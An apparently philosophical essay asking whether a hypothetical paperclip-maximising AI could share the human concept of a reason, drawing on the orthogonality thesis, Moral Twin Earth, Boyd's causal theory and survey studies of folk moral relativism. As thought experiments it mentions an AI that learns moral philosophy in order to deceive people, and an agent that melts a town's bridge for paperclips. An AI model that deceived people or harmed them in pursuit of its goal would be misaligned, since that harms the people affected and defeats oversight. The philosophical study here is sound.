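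This condition should not require actual doubt. A believer who has never questioned his religion can understand someone who does. Likewise, the paperclip agent could be entirely confident that paperclips are worth making, as long as it understood what we meant when we said they weren't.

A pure maximiser, whose practical thinking consists only of working out what would yield the most paperclips, cannot meet this condition. It can doubt whether the steel is suitable or whether a bent wire counts as a paperclip, but it cannot ask whether paperclips are worth making, because it measures worth only by the number of paperclips.

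Making the machine uncertain about its goal would not be enough to give it the concept of a reason. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that it was built to make paperclips and a 30% chance that it was built to make staples. It could resolve that uncertainty by reading its own specification, whereas Jill could not settle whether to ram the car by finding out exactly how strong her urge was.

A very capable maximiser would still learn a lot about human doubts. In a passage quoted in the essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers an AI that has mastered human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its paperclip directive. He accepts that such an AI is possible, but not that its possibility is trivial. It might understand our concept of a reason the way a historian who doesn't cast horoscopes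 understands the concepts of astrology. But Chappell needs an agent that uses our concept to reach a verdict about the bridge, and this AI doesn't.

Philosophers still dispute whether anyone's basic goals are open to rational criticism. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, rejects the answer he gave in an earlier book and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. The paperclip agent can have the concept of a reason without settling this dispute. It could understand criticism of its goal and reject it, as many human subjectivists would.

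So a pure maximiser does not have our concept, but an agent that wants only paperclips might. Its designer could give it the ability to ask what is worth doing without giving it any desire for towns or bridges. If it then concluded that only paperclips were worth making, it would be the agent Chappell describes.

### Intelligence and final goals

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This bears on a possible objection that a machine intelligent enough to ask what there is reason to do would be too intelligent to answer "make paperclips".

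The thesis is only about which goals an intelligent agent could have, so it is compatible with some goals being better than others. According to Bostrom, it is enough for the thesis to be true that an agent, however intelligent, could have standing desires "of some sufficient, overriding strength". Suppose there is a mind-independent standard, and a superintelligent machine knows that by this standard it should leave the bridge alone. This knowledge might give it some inclination to do so, but if its desire for paperclips is stronger, it will melt the bridge anyway. A realist about reasons can accept all of this. The thesis conflicts only with the further view that every sufficiently intelligent agent would both recognise the standard and follow it.

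*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends something close to that further view. The argument starts from Parfit's imagined man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will come on a future Tuesday, which he never cares about. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day. The essayist thinks that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would give up this preference. On this view, a machine vastly more intelligent than any human would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not, and would change its goal.

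The essayist considers the objection that a machine might become better only at achieving its goals, not at choosing them, and replies that general intelligence should extend to every subject. To take over the world, an AI would need to know calculus and to know that there can't be married bachelors. If it can discover truths like these, it should be able to discover moral truths too. As further evidence, the essayist points out that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, talks about morality as coherently as other subjects.

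The comparison with calculus is weak. A machine that gets calculus wrong will build factories that don't work, so it has to correct the mistake to make more paperclips, but one that is wrong about whether pleasure is worth pursuing may make just as many paperclips as before. Coherent talk about morality is not good evidence either, since a planner that gained from talking to humans would learn to talk this way. The essayist also assumes moral realism, which the essay puts at about 85% likely, and ends up giving the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds.

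Even if the essayist is right, the essayist's argument is compatible with the first step of Chappell's. A machine can conclude that paperclips aren't worth pursuing only if it can ask whether they are, so the essayist assumes that an agent with this goal can have the concept of a reason. The essayist's argument would show at most that the agent would not keep its goal if it reasoned perfectly. Chappell's agent need not reason perfectly, since he allows that it may be wrong about what is worth wanting.

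The orthogonality thesis is only limited support for Chappell's view, because it is about goals and intelligence, not concepts. The planner and the indifferent agent would confirm it just as well as the paperclip agent would.

### Whether human beings share the concept

If we aren't sure that human beings share a single concept of a reason, it may seem odd to ask whether a machine could have ours. Parfit came to suspect that some of the best-known philosophers of his time did not have the concept he was writing about.

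In *Normativity*, Parfit (2006) concluded that there was a use of "matters" that Richard Hare did not understand. Hare had a young Swiss guest who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare told him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, so we can always ask whose concern it is. The guest was concerned about several things. Hare also wrote that he did not understand what people meant by the "objectivity of values" and had never met anyone who did. When objectivists believe that an act is wrong, they are thinking about the act, not about their own experience of disapproving of it.

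Parfit made a similar charge against Williams, who held that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it might serve motivations the person already has. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, recalls that in their discussions Parfit returned to Williams's paper on the subject "over and over again". Parfit eventually wrote that he understood what Williams meant by "a reason" but that he himself meant something else. If "she has a reason to go" means only that going would serve some motive of hers, it is a psychological claim. The theory that all our reasons come from our desires would then be true by definition, although it was supposed to be a controversial view about what we have reason to do. Williams, in turn, thought his opponents had never explained what it could mean to say that someone has a reason unconnected with anything they care about.

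If Parfit is right, he and Williams were not disagreeing about reasons. Williams would have been using the word "reason" for a relation to the agent's motives, just as the relabeller uses it for a relation to paperclips.

Finlay thinks this is too pessimistic. He distinguishes the definition a philosopher offers from whatever determines what the philosopher is talking about. Eighteenth-century chemists who disagreed about what water was made of could all point to the stuff in rivers and rain. A chemist who defined water as an element was still talking about water, but was wrong about it. Similarly, philosophers can point to examples of normative judgments, such as "I ought to jump" in the burning hotel, and disagree about what these judgments have in common.

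Examples alone will not identify the subject, because the examples in any set have many things in common. The words philosophers cite, for instance, are mostly English. Finlay therefore also identifies these judgments by their role in closing deliberation. Parfit might object that some people never make normative judgments and close their deliberation in some other way. But he would agree that *some* agents, including himself, close it with judgments of this kind, and that is enough to identify the kind he means. Williams could be talking about the same kind of judgment while holding a very different theory of it.

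This is more convincing than Parfit's charge, because people have a mistaken theory of a concept much more often than they lack the concept. Presumably Williams, like everyone else, sometimes wondered what he ought to do. Philosophers also differ in smaller ways, and no one concludes that they are talking about different things. Most would say that the fact that walnuts will kill you *is* a reason not to eat them. According to Broome's *Giving reasons and given reasons*, Parfit thought that such a fact *gives* you a reason and did not say that it is one, so his own concept of a reason differed from most philosophers'.

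Finlay thinks we are justified in being optimistic that the rivals share a concept, though he does not claim to have proved it. His grounds are that they are all humans with the same cognitive faculties, belong to one linguistic community, mostly apply words like "ought" to the same acts, and use these words in similar ways to guide their conduct and communicate with others. He adds that Parfit and Williams may have disagreed less than one would expect about which particular reasons people have.

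The paperclip agent has only some of these similarities to us. Its faculties may be very unlike ours, and it applies "ought" to many acts that we condemn. But it uses the word to guide its own conduct, and could use it to criticise ours. If it learned the word from us, as an artificial agent trained on human writing would, it would also belong to our linguistic community.

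## Sharing a concept without sharing verdicts: the missionary, Moral Twin Earth and survey evidence

Suppose the paperclip agent has its own language, and a linguist must translate the word it uses when it decides to melt the bridge. The agent uses this word to settle what to do and to criticise us, so "ought" seems the obvious translation. But it applies the word to almost nothing that we think anyone ought to do. If thinkers who share a concept must apply it to roughly the same things, the linguist should look for another translation. Philosophers have tested this requirement on imaginary communities, and psychologists have since asked ordinary people about similar cases.

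### The missionary and the cannibals

Richard Hare published an early case of this kind in 1952, which Baker retells in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*. A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals and begins to translate their language, which happens to have words that sound exactly like "good" and "bad". The missionary calls people good if they are helpful and humble and forgive their enemies, but the cannibals call such people "bad". They save "good" for those who enslave their rivals, lord it over others and collect many skulls. Yet much like the missionary, they recommend, choose and reward whatever they call "good".

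If the missionary translates by what the cannibals apply the word to, their "good" means "bad". He and they then agree about an act of treachery that he calls "bad" and they call "good". If he translates by what they use the word to do, their "good" means "good", and they disagree with him about the act. Baker finds it more natural to see this as a disagreement, and most readers probably will too.

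We translate colour words differently. If the cannibals called everything that looks green "red" and everything that looks red "green", we would conclude that their "red" means "green", not that they were all wrong about the colour of grass. Baker takes the usual rule in translation to be that, other things being equal, two words mean the same only if competent speakers apply them to roughly the same things, but "good" seems to be an exception.

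The story supports step 2 of Chappell's argument, that having a concept does not fix one's verdicts. It gives less support to step 3, which requires that the missionary's and the cannibals' verdicts cannot both be true. Hare himself explained the case by holding that "good" is a word for commending things. On his explanation, the missionary commends forgiveness and the cannibals commend skull-collecting, and they can clash in this way without describing anything.

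### Twin Earth and Boyd's causal theory

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound he called XYZ instead of H2O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". If one of us says "water is H2O" and one of them says "water is not H2O", they don't seem to disagree, because each is talking about the liquid on their own planet. Many philosophers concluded that what "water" refers to depends on speakers' surroundings as well as on what is in their heads.

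Richard Boyd extended this idea to moral words in 1988. On his theory, a word refers to a property if people's dealings with that property tend, over time, to make what they say with the word truer of it. The property then "causally regulates" their use of the word. Brogaard and Slote (2022) explain the model behind Boyd's theory in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*. Someone attaches the word "water" to the drinkable liquid that fills wells and rivers. Other people pick up the word, intending to refer to the same thing, and pass it on. Centuries later, speakers who know nothing about the word's origin still refer to that liquid, because an unbroken chain of use connects them to it.

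Boyd suggested that the regulating property for moral goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including love, friendship, health, physical recreation and control over one's own life. His theory lets a moral realist hold that goodness is a natural property and still answer Moore, because people could also understand the word "water" and wonder whether water was H2O.

Boyd's theory has the same structure as the one Chappell attributed to Yudkowsky. Both make "right" a rigid designator and explain what it refers to by a fact about the speakers. For Boyd, this fact is the history of a community's dealings with some property, while for Yudkowsky it is the speaker's own values. An argument that two communities could differ in this fact and still contradict each other would therefore threaten both theories.

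### The argument from Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons published such an argument in the early 1990s. They imagined another planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose people also use a word "right". *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* collects what they and later philosophers have stipulated about the planet. The twins apply "right" to acts and institutions, and use it when they reason about well-being. They are normally disposed to do what they judge "right", and they give these judgments special importance when deciding what to do. They tend to feel guilt and shame when they do something they call "wrong".

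The twins differ from us in which property regulates their use of "right". In the version Chappell gives in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), the property of maximising happiness regulates our use, while the twins' use is regulated by conformity to Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. Suppose the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. One of us says pushing him is right, and a twin says it isn't.

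1. If Boyd's theory is true, a community's word "right" refers to the natural property that causally regulates the community's use of it.
2. One property regulates our use of "right", and a different property regulates the twins' use.
3. So if Boyd's theory is true, our "right" and the twins' "right" refer to different properties.
4. In that case "pushing him is right", said by one of us, and "pushing him isn't right", said by a twin, can both be true, and the speakers are talking past each other.
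5. If that were so, competent speakers who thought about the case should judge that the dispute is merely verbal, as they do with "water".
6. They judge instead that the two speakers really disagree.
7. So Boyd's theory is wrong about "right".

Premise 1 is Boyd's own view and premise 2 describes the imagined case, so a defender of Boyd will mostly attack 5 or 6. Premise 5 assumes that people have settled intuitions about words like "water". *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* (Wisdom 2021) tested whether English speakers treat words for natural kinds as rigid, and found that their intuitions are less uniform than Horgan and Timmons need. If people are divided about "water" as well, the contrast between "water" and "right" is weaker evidence that the two words work differently.

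Horgan and Timmons believed they could build a similar case against any naturalist account of how moral words get their reference. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think any version of naturalist realism is hopeless if the objection applies to it.

Chappell considers what he calls perhaps the most promising reply, that "right" refers to whatever would regulate its use under ideal conditions, and that all possible agents would agree under those conditions. He thinks this reply faces a dilemma. If ideal conditions require only good procedure, such as making one's views consistent, agents who start from different places may end up with different but equally coherent views. If ideal conditions also require having the correct views, the naturalist has to say what makes one coherent view correct and another not, which the account of reference was supposed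 to explain. The paperclip agent illustrates the first half of the dilemma. Its goal is already consistent, so making its views more coherent gives it no reason to care about the town.

The argument applies equally to "ought" and "reason" as people use them to deliberate, advise and criticise. Philosophers often take it as evidence that a concept's role in guiding action helps determine its content, though Matti Eklund has asked whether two concepts could play the same role and still refer to different things.

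### The paperclip agent as the twin

Moral Twin Earth, as Horgan and Timmons describe it, is only a small problem for Yudkowsky's view. The twins care about well-being and feel guilt, and he recommends assuming that other people share our values until we have evidence that they don't. He can say that we and the twins are trying to work out the same enormous computation and that at least one side is mistaken about footbridges. To find a case he can't handle this way, we have to remove the shared values and keep only the way the word guides action, as in the case of the paperclip agent.

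The artificial agent has much less in common with us than the twins do. It need not feel guilt, and it thinks about well-being only as something that might help or hinder making paperclips. But it uses "ought" to settle what to do, and it could use the word to criticise us. It might tell us, for example, that we are mistaken to leave the bridge's good steel standing, because the needs of the people who cross it do not count in favour of anything. If its "ought" meant "would yield the most paperclips", it would be accusing us of miscounting paperclips, and it knows that we have counted correctly. Its criticism makes sense only if it thinks that we agree about the number of paperclips but have drawn the wrong conclusion about what to do.

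This is a good reason to translate its word as "ought", and it distinguishes the paperclip agent from the relabeller, for whom "ought" was just an abbreviation. But it doesn't prove that the agent's word refers to what ours does. On Boyd's theory, people can use a word competently for centuries without knowing which property it picks out. So Boyd could accept that the agent's "ought" isn't synonymous with "would yield the most paperclips" and still hold that it refers to the property of yielding the most paperclips. To rule this out, we have to rely on the intuition that the two verdicts contradict each other.

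The intuition is less secure in this case, because nobody has argued with someone who thought that only paperclips were worth making. Consequentialists and Kantians do argue with each other, in one language, so when we imagine the twins we can draw on our reactions to arguments we have heard. Hare's cannibals want power and trophies, as many human beings have. With the paperclip agent, the impression of a real disagreement is fairly strong when we picture it replying to our reasons, and fades when we picture it melting steel without replying. We should expect this if the impression depends on the agent's using the concept to deliberate and criticise, but it also means that a description with little detail about the agent will not produce a reliable intuition.

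### Are these intuitions good evidence?

In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), David Merli similarly argues that Horgan and Timmons describe the original case too sparsely and that it loses its force once someone fills in the details. He also thinks that taking their stipulations seriously gives us reason to revise our first reaction. Finally, he suggests that a naturalist could treat moral judgments as descriptions and the last "ought" before action as the expression of a practical attitude. We and the twins would then use "right" to describe different properties but would still be in conflict about what to do.

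Merli's compromise may work for moral words, but it doesn't help a naturalist with the paperclip agent, because the agent's judgment about the bridge is the final "ought" judgment before it acts. Anyone who accepts the compromise is an expressivist about that judgment, which Chappell takes to aim at a mind-independent standard.

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, asks what sorts of evidence should constrain a theory of what normative words mean. Her main objection, which Sinhababu quotes in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, is that Horgan and Timmons's case takes more skill in comparing languages than we can expect of ordinary speakers. Putnam asks readers whether their own word "water" applies to XYZ, which competent speakers should be good at judging. Horgan and Timmons ask readers whether a word in another, merely hypothetical language means the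 same as "right", and whether people who use the two words can disagree.

Her objection is serious if the paperclip agent speaks its own language. It has less force if the agent learned English from us, since we are then judging what someone has said in our own language, as we do every day. But Boyd can then explain the disagreement too. If the agent picked up "ought" from human beings and meant to use it as they do, its word refers to whatever regulates our use of ours, and the agent contradicts us about that. Yudkowsky can't give this explanation, because on his account the agent's own values fix what its word refers to, wherever it learned the word.

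### Cases with only one person

Sinhababu avoids Dowell's objection with cases in which nobody has to interpret anyone else. In the first, *Alien Nurse*, an astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows of two almost identical planets the astronaut might have come from, and asks whether one should push the man off the footbridge. The astronaut answers that pushing him would be wrong. The nurse explains that people on one planet, D-Earth, agree, and that treating others as ends in themselves has regulated their moral concepts for millennia. On C-Earth, aggregate happiness has regulated moral concepts, and people think one should push him. Investigators then discover that the spaceship came from C-Earth, so the astronaut's opinion results from brain damage.

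Sinhababu thinks the natural answer is that this does not settle whether pushing the man is right. Facts about causal regulation do settle such questions for other words. If the astronaut had said that water is H2O, and then learned that XYZ regulated the use of "water" at home and that the crash had scrambled her scientific beliefs, she would accept that water is XYZ. If she had picked out a short man as her friend Ben, and then learned that a tall man regulated her use of the name, she would accept that Ben is tall. For readers who already think that one should push the man, Sinhababu suggests replacing C-Earth with K-Earth, where "right" applies to killing strangers. Few people who learned they were born there would conclude that killing strangers is right.

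The second case, *Grim Arc*, is set on a planet like ours. An educated person there expects moral opinion to move towards happiness for all creatures and respect for rational agents. Then politicians start winning elections by proudly expressing sexist and racist values, and she wonders whether the concern for happiness and respect was only a brief interruption. If considerations of gender, class and race turned out to be the strongest influences on moral concepts over all of history, Boyd's theory would imply that sexism and racism are right. Sinhababu would accept that water is XYZ if XYZ turned out to regulate "water", but would not start believing that racism is right.

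These cases make the argument against Boyd more secure, because readers only have to make moral judgments in their own words. But they don't help Chappell against Yudkowsky. On Yudkowsky's account, the astronaut's own values, rather than the history of C-Earth, fix what her word refers to, so his theory predicts her answer. A one-person case against him would have to be about her values. If the nurse could show the astronaut that she would come to favour pushing the man after hearing every argument, the astronaut would find this much harder to dismiss than a fact about where her spaceship came from.

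*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* concerns a person's reasoning over time and adapts a case of Paul Boghossian's, in which Peter moves from Earth to Twin Earth without realising it. Boghossian holds that if surroundings determine what our thoughts are about, Peter will end up with two concepts that he can't tell apart, one of H2O and one of XYZ. Peter thinks "there is water in this lake", remembers a lake on Earth, thinks "there was water in that lake", and concludes that there is water in both. His reasoning seems faultless to him, but it equivocates, because "water" means something different in each premise. Boghossian objects that a rational person should be able to avoid such a simple fallacy just by thinking.

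In the normative version, Simon moves between Earth and a planet where "ought" plays the same part in deliberation, advice and criticism but a different property regulates its use. Suppose he remembers judging on Earth that he ought to keep a certain promise, and now judges that he ought not to. He thinks he has changed his mind. On a causal theory, his old and new thoughts may have different contents, so both could be true. The theory seems to misdescribe what has happened in his thinking.

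Unlike Sinhababu's cases, this argument can be used against Yudkowsky. Imagine an agent that once cared about towns, came to want only paperclips, and now says, "I used to think I ought to leave the bridge standing, and I was wrong." If the agent's values at each time fixed what it meant by "ought" at that time, its earlier judgment may have been true, and it has not discovered a mistake. Yudkowsky would accept this, since he thinks rewiring someone's sense of elegance gives them a new subject rather than a new opinion about the old one. But the agent remembers its earlier reasoning and now answers it point by point, which looks very much like changing one's mind.

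### What people say in surveys

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues gave university students a case very similar to the paperclip agent's. Earlier researchers had asked about disputes between similar people and found that most participants thought only one side could be right. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, for example, about 78% of participants thought this about a dispute over whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how much the two sides had in common.

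In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by at random. For each act, a classmate thinks it is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. In one condition, this other person was Sam, an ordinary student at the same college. In another, he was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. In the third, he was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial who has no interest in friendship or love and whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two people who disagreed must be wrong.

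Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern among 151 students in Singapore. When 61 students in Charleston considered all three cases together, their averages were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, so they did not regard the difference between their answers as a mistake to correct. In a further study with 118 students, answers depended little on whether the killer was American or Algerian, but they still depended on who was judging the killing.

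Two more studies, both with students at Duke University, tested other explanations. The first tested whether participants thought that people from remote cultures could be right about anything. The researchers randomly assigned 88 students to consider either moral disputes with a Mamilon or a Mamilon who thought that pasta grows on trees and that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. Average agreement that someone must be wrong was 3.3 for the moral disputes and 5.5 for the factual errors. The last study tested whether participants took "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". In it, 90 students rated either whether at least one belief must be incorrect or whether at least one person must lack good reason for their belief. For moral disputes, they agreed less that a belief must be incorrect (2.9) than that someone must lack good reason (4.4), so they apparently didn't treat the two as the same.

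In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe (2018) then examined whether people think two speakers can disagree even if both are correct. In their version, Jim overhears one of three speakers (Sam, a tribesman or an alien) say that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and contradicts the speaker. In one experiment, 521 people recruited online rated either whether at least one of the judgments must be incorrect or whether the speakers disagree. The table compares their average ratings with those from the first study by Sarkissian and colleagues.

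| Who denies that the act was wrong | At least one must be wrong (Sarkissian and colleagues) | At least one must be incorrect (Khoo and Knobe) | The two disagree (Khoo and Knobe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the same culture | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Participants were almost as ready to say that Jim disagreed with the alien as that he disagreed with Sam, but much less ready to say that either Jim or the alien must be incorrect. Khoo and Knobe found a similar result in an experiment with 248 people, which asked whether it was appropriate for Jim to answer "No". For the alien, the average rating was 5.4 for the appropriateness of "No" and 3.8 for "at least one must be incorrect". In a third experiment, with 299 people, the gap between the two ratings appeared again for the stabbing (5.1 and 3.7),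 but it was small and not statistically significant for the alien's claim about Napoleon's helicopter (5.6 and 5.2).

This is a problem for Chappell, because step 3 requires the paperclip agent and the human to contradict each other, and the main evidence that they do is that they seem to disagree. Khoo and Knobe's participants often accepted that two people disagreed without accepting that they contradicted each other. People can disagree without contradicting each other in simpler cases too, as when one person says "Let's get a coffee" and another answers "No, let's get a beer."

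But the figures don't show that people in general are relativists about aliens. An average of 4.2 is just above the middle of the scale, and the answers varied widely, as they did in the study by Sarkissian and colleagues. People appear to be divided or unsure. Their answers about Sam also fit Chappell's remarks about Bob and Jane, two members of the same community who argue about abortion.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, identified a more specific problem, which is that participants may have assumed the tribesman or alien did not understand the harm. A creature with no interest in love or friendship might not realise what a stabbing does to someone. Sousa and colleagues replicated the earlier result and also asked participants how they thought the other party understood the act. The answers supported their suspicion. They then changed the design to address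 this, and in one study varied whether the alien could understand the harm. With these changes, participants gave objectivist answers at high rates, meaning they thought only the party who condemned the act was correct.

This test suits Chappell's purposes better, because he supposes that both sides know all the facts. The paperclip agent understands exactly what the loss of the bridge would do to the town. The newer results therefore give step 3 some support, whereas the older ones seemed to count against it. Sousa and colleagues limit their claim to harmful acts that people perceive as unjust, so the results may not extend to other disputes, such as whether to turn an empty planet into paperclips.

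### From answers to concepts

Hopster reports that critics of experimental philosophy think surveys are badly suited to examining people's reflective commitments. Khoo and Knobe defend a more modest use. Suppose foreign linguists want to know what "here" means in English. They tell English speakers that one person says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" and a person somewhere else says "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second". They then ask whether at least one of the two must be incorrect. The speakers may know no physics and give the wrong answer, but the linguists can still learn something about "here" from their answers, provided the speakers understand the word.

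But to learn this, the linguists would need to know what the speakers believe about light. Someone who thinks light travels at the same speed everywhere will say that one of the two must be incorrect, and someone who thinks its speed varies will say that both could be correct, though they understand "here" in the same way. Answers about morality may likewise depend on a theory as well as on the concept. A student who thinks morality is relative to culture will say that the classmate and the Pentar could both be right. Her answer doesn't show that her concept of wrongness is relative, just as Williams's theory of reasons didn't show that he lacked Parfit's concept.

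Sarkissian and colleagues also told participants that the Pentar thinks the act is morally *permissible*, which assumes that a creature devoted to pentagons can have a moral concept. A participant who doubted this had no way to say so. She might have answered that both could be correct because she thought the Pentar meant something else by "permissible", as Yudkowsky would say. Another participant might have given the same answer because she thought the Pentar shared our concept and that the concept allowed both verdicts to be true. The rating scale does not distinguish these two participants, although Chappell disagrees with each for a different reason.

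All these questions were also about what is morally wrong, while the paperclip agent judges what there is most reason to do. Someone might think moral rules vary between forms of life, as rules of etiquette do, and still think there is a single answer to whether Dylan had good enough reason to stab a stranger. A closer test would describe an alien that fully understands the harm, wants only pentagons and concludes that there is most reason to make them. Researchers could then ask separately whether the alien means what we mean by "reason", and whether it and a human who disputes its conclusion could both be correct.

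## Whether real disagreement requires a shared concept

People who mean different things by a word are usually talking past each other, so the apparent disagreement between the human and the paperclip agent about the bridge might suggest that they mean the same thing by "ought". Hare drew the same conclusion about the missionary and the cannibals, as did Horgan and Timmons about Moral Twin Earth. If the inference is sound, a real disagreement between the human and the agent would count against Yudkowsky's account.

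Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, split the inference from disagreement to shared meaning into two steps. The first goes from two speakers' disagreement to a conflict between their sentences, and the second from that conflict to shared meanings. Plunkett and Sundell mostly accept the second step, though it has exceptions. If I say that John is not tall, meaning for a philosopher, and you say that he is tall, meaning for a basketball player, our claims conflict even though we are using different standards.

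They deny that when two people disagree, the sentences they say must conflict. Suppose someone says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and someone else answers, "No, there are two." On a common theory of number words, "there is one" literally means that there is at least one, so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first believes, and has conveyed, that there is exactly one.

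### Arguing about how to use a word

The speakers in the helium case mean the same things by their words, but Plunkett and Sundell think people can also disagree when they mean different things. Their example is a dispute that the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Suppose one caller says that Secretariat is an athlete and another says that he isn't. They know the same facts about his speed and the races he won, but one consistently uses "athlete" for animals as well as people, and the other uses it only for people.

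This is some evidence that they mean different things by "athlete", in which case each has said something true. But each is also recommending a way of using the word. One thinks it should cover horses, and the other thinks it shouldn't. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*. It can be worth having, because people we call athletes receive esteem and sometimes money.

The callers don't have to realise they are arguing about a word. Plunkett and Sundell doubt that ordinary speakers have intuitions about such fine distinctions. They also distinguish what a dispute is about from why people are having it. A couple who have to decide which car to buy may argue about whether Subarus are good cars, but the argument is still about Subarus.

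Plunkett and Sundell treat Moral Twin Earth similarly. Each side thinks its own concept is the one to use in deciding how to treat people. Each side thought this before the planets made contact, so the disagreement doesn't depend on a conversation or a common language.

A defender of Yudkowsky could try this with the paperclip agent. If the agent's "ought" refers to the paperclip property *P* and the human's to her own property *H*, they might still be disagreeing about which property the agent should decide by. But this "should" raises the original problem again. When the radio callers argue about how they should use "athlete", they can mean the same thing by "should". But if the agent's "should" refers to *P*, then "I should decide by *P*" means only that deciding by *P* would lead to the most paperclips, and the human agrees with that. When she says "You should decide by *H*", she is talking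 about *H*, and the agent can agree with that too.

The defender could restore the disagreement by saying that the human and the agent share a more basic concept of what one should do, which they use to choose between *P* and *H*. This would concede most of what Chappell claims. The defender could instead say that the two have conflicting wants or plans about how the agent decides, but then the appeal to words doesn't help explain the disagreement.

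Plunkett and Sundell recognise that basic normative terms, perhaps including "ought" and "good", are the hardest cases for their analysis, but they think that even here disagreement does not establish shared meaning without considerable further argument. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, make the difficulty clearer. They discuss "conceptual ethics", the study of which concepts we should use, and find strong reasons to appeal to authoritative norms in that study. If those are norms about what we really ought to do, we can't explain every dispute about "ought" as a dispute about which concept to use, because that explanation itself relies on "ought".

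The metalinguistic account leaves room for mistakes. If a chef tells a biology class that tomatoes are not fruit, a biologist can object that the chef's use of "fruit" is worse for biology because it groups things that don't belong together in nature. Plunkett and Sundell add that there could be fundamental normative facts about which concepts to use. If there were, the paperclip agent could be wrong to decide by *P*, however much it wanted paperclips. But such facts would supply Chappell's mind-independent standard, so they would not help Yudkowsky.

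### Conflicting beliefs behind the words

In *Moral Kombat* (2024), Elliott and Isserow also deny that disagreement requires shared meaning, but without relying on disputes about words. They defend analytic naturalism, the view that a community's moral theory gives its moral words their meaning. On this view, "obligatory" refers to whatever natural property best fits the role that obligation has in the community's moral opinions and practices. Communities with different moral theories may therefore use the word for different properties.

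They define a disagreement as a pair of incompatible beliefs about the answer to some question. The believers need not be aware of the conflict or able to put it into words. A dispute is an attempt to express a disagreement, and it can go wrong in various ways without being merely verbal. Their examples use two characters from the video game *Mortal Kombat*, Sonya from Earthrealm and Kano from Outworld. Kano says it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. On Outworld, "conscious" means "able to speak". Sonya misunderstood him, but the two still disagree, because some beings that can speak are also conscious in her sense, and he thinks it is fine to torture them.

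In another example, Sonya and Kano know that their match will start when it next rains. Kano sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya answers that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but she still disagrees with him because she thinks the wind will carry the storm away.

Elliott and Isserow suppose that Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, Kano says it isn't, and both are right in their own languages. Each speaker's community thinks that what it calls "obligations" provide especially weighty reasons. Sonya therefore believes there are usually weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and Kano believes there aren't. Their beliefs conflict even though they mean different things by "obligatory".

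The example relies on Sonya and Kano sharing a concept of what one ought to do, all things considered, but whether we share that concept with the paperclip agent is the point in question. Elliott and Isserow consider what would happen if this concept differed too. They argue that if two communities connect their normative words to the rest of the world in similar ways but apply them to different acts, their theories will probably conflict on non-normative matters.

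That may well be true of communities with ordinary gaps in their knowledge. But Chappell's human and agent know all the relevant facts. Suppose the human's theory of reasons included the claim that anyone who thinks clearly will be moved by the needs of a town. If the agent is a counterexample, she knows this and will give the claim up. Once she and the agent have corrected their theories in this way, they have no conflicting beliefs about the non-normative world, so if they still disagree, it must be in some other way.

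### Conflicting wants

A. J. Ayer noticed a problem for the theory that "thrift is a virtue" means "I approve of thrift". If one person called thrift a virtue and another called it a vice, each would only be reporting their own attitude, and both statements could be true. He concluded that people never really dispute about questions of value. C. L. Stevenson thought that any adequate account of "good" must allow for such disputes, and he explained them as *disagreement in attitude*. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes, so that they cannot both be satisfied. They can disagree in this way even if their beliefs do not conflict.

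Chappell grants that Yudkowsky can give this explanation, but it leaves out any fundamental conflict of moral *judgment*. Chappell's correspondents used the example of aliens who eat babies. Chappell thinks there is no reason to want babies to be eaten for its own sake. He means this as a claim about what is reasonable, which the aliens could deny, and not as a prediction about their behavior or a definition of "reason".

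Chappell is right that the two kinds of conflict are different, because each can occur without the other. A general may want the enemy to abandon a hill and also think that the enemy has every reason to hold it. Two historians may disagree about whether Caesar had good reason to cross the Rubicon, though neither has any stake in what he did. Like the general, the human could want the bridge to stand while agreeing that the agent has most reason to melt it, and they would then be in conflict without disagreeing about reasons.

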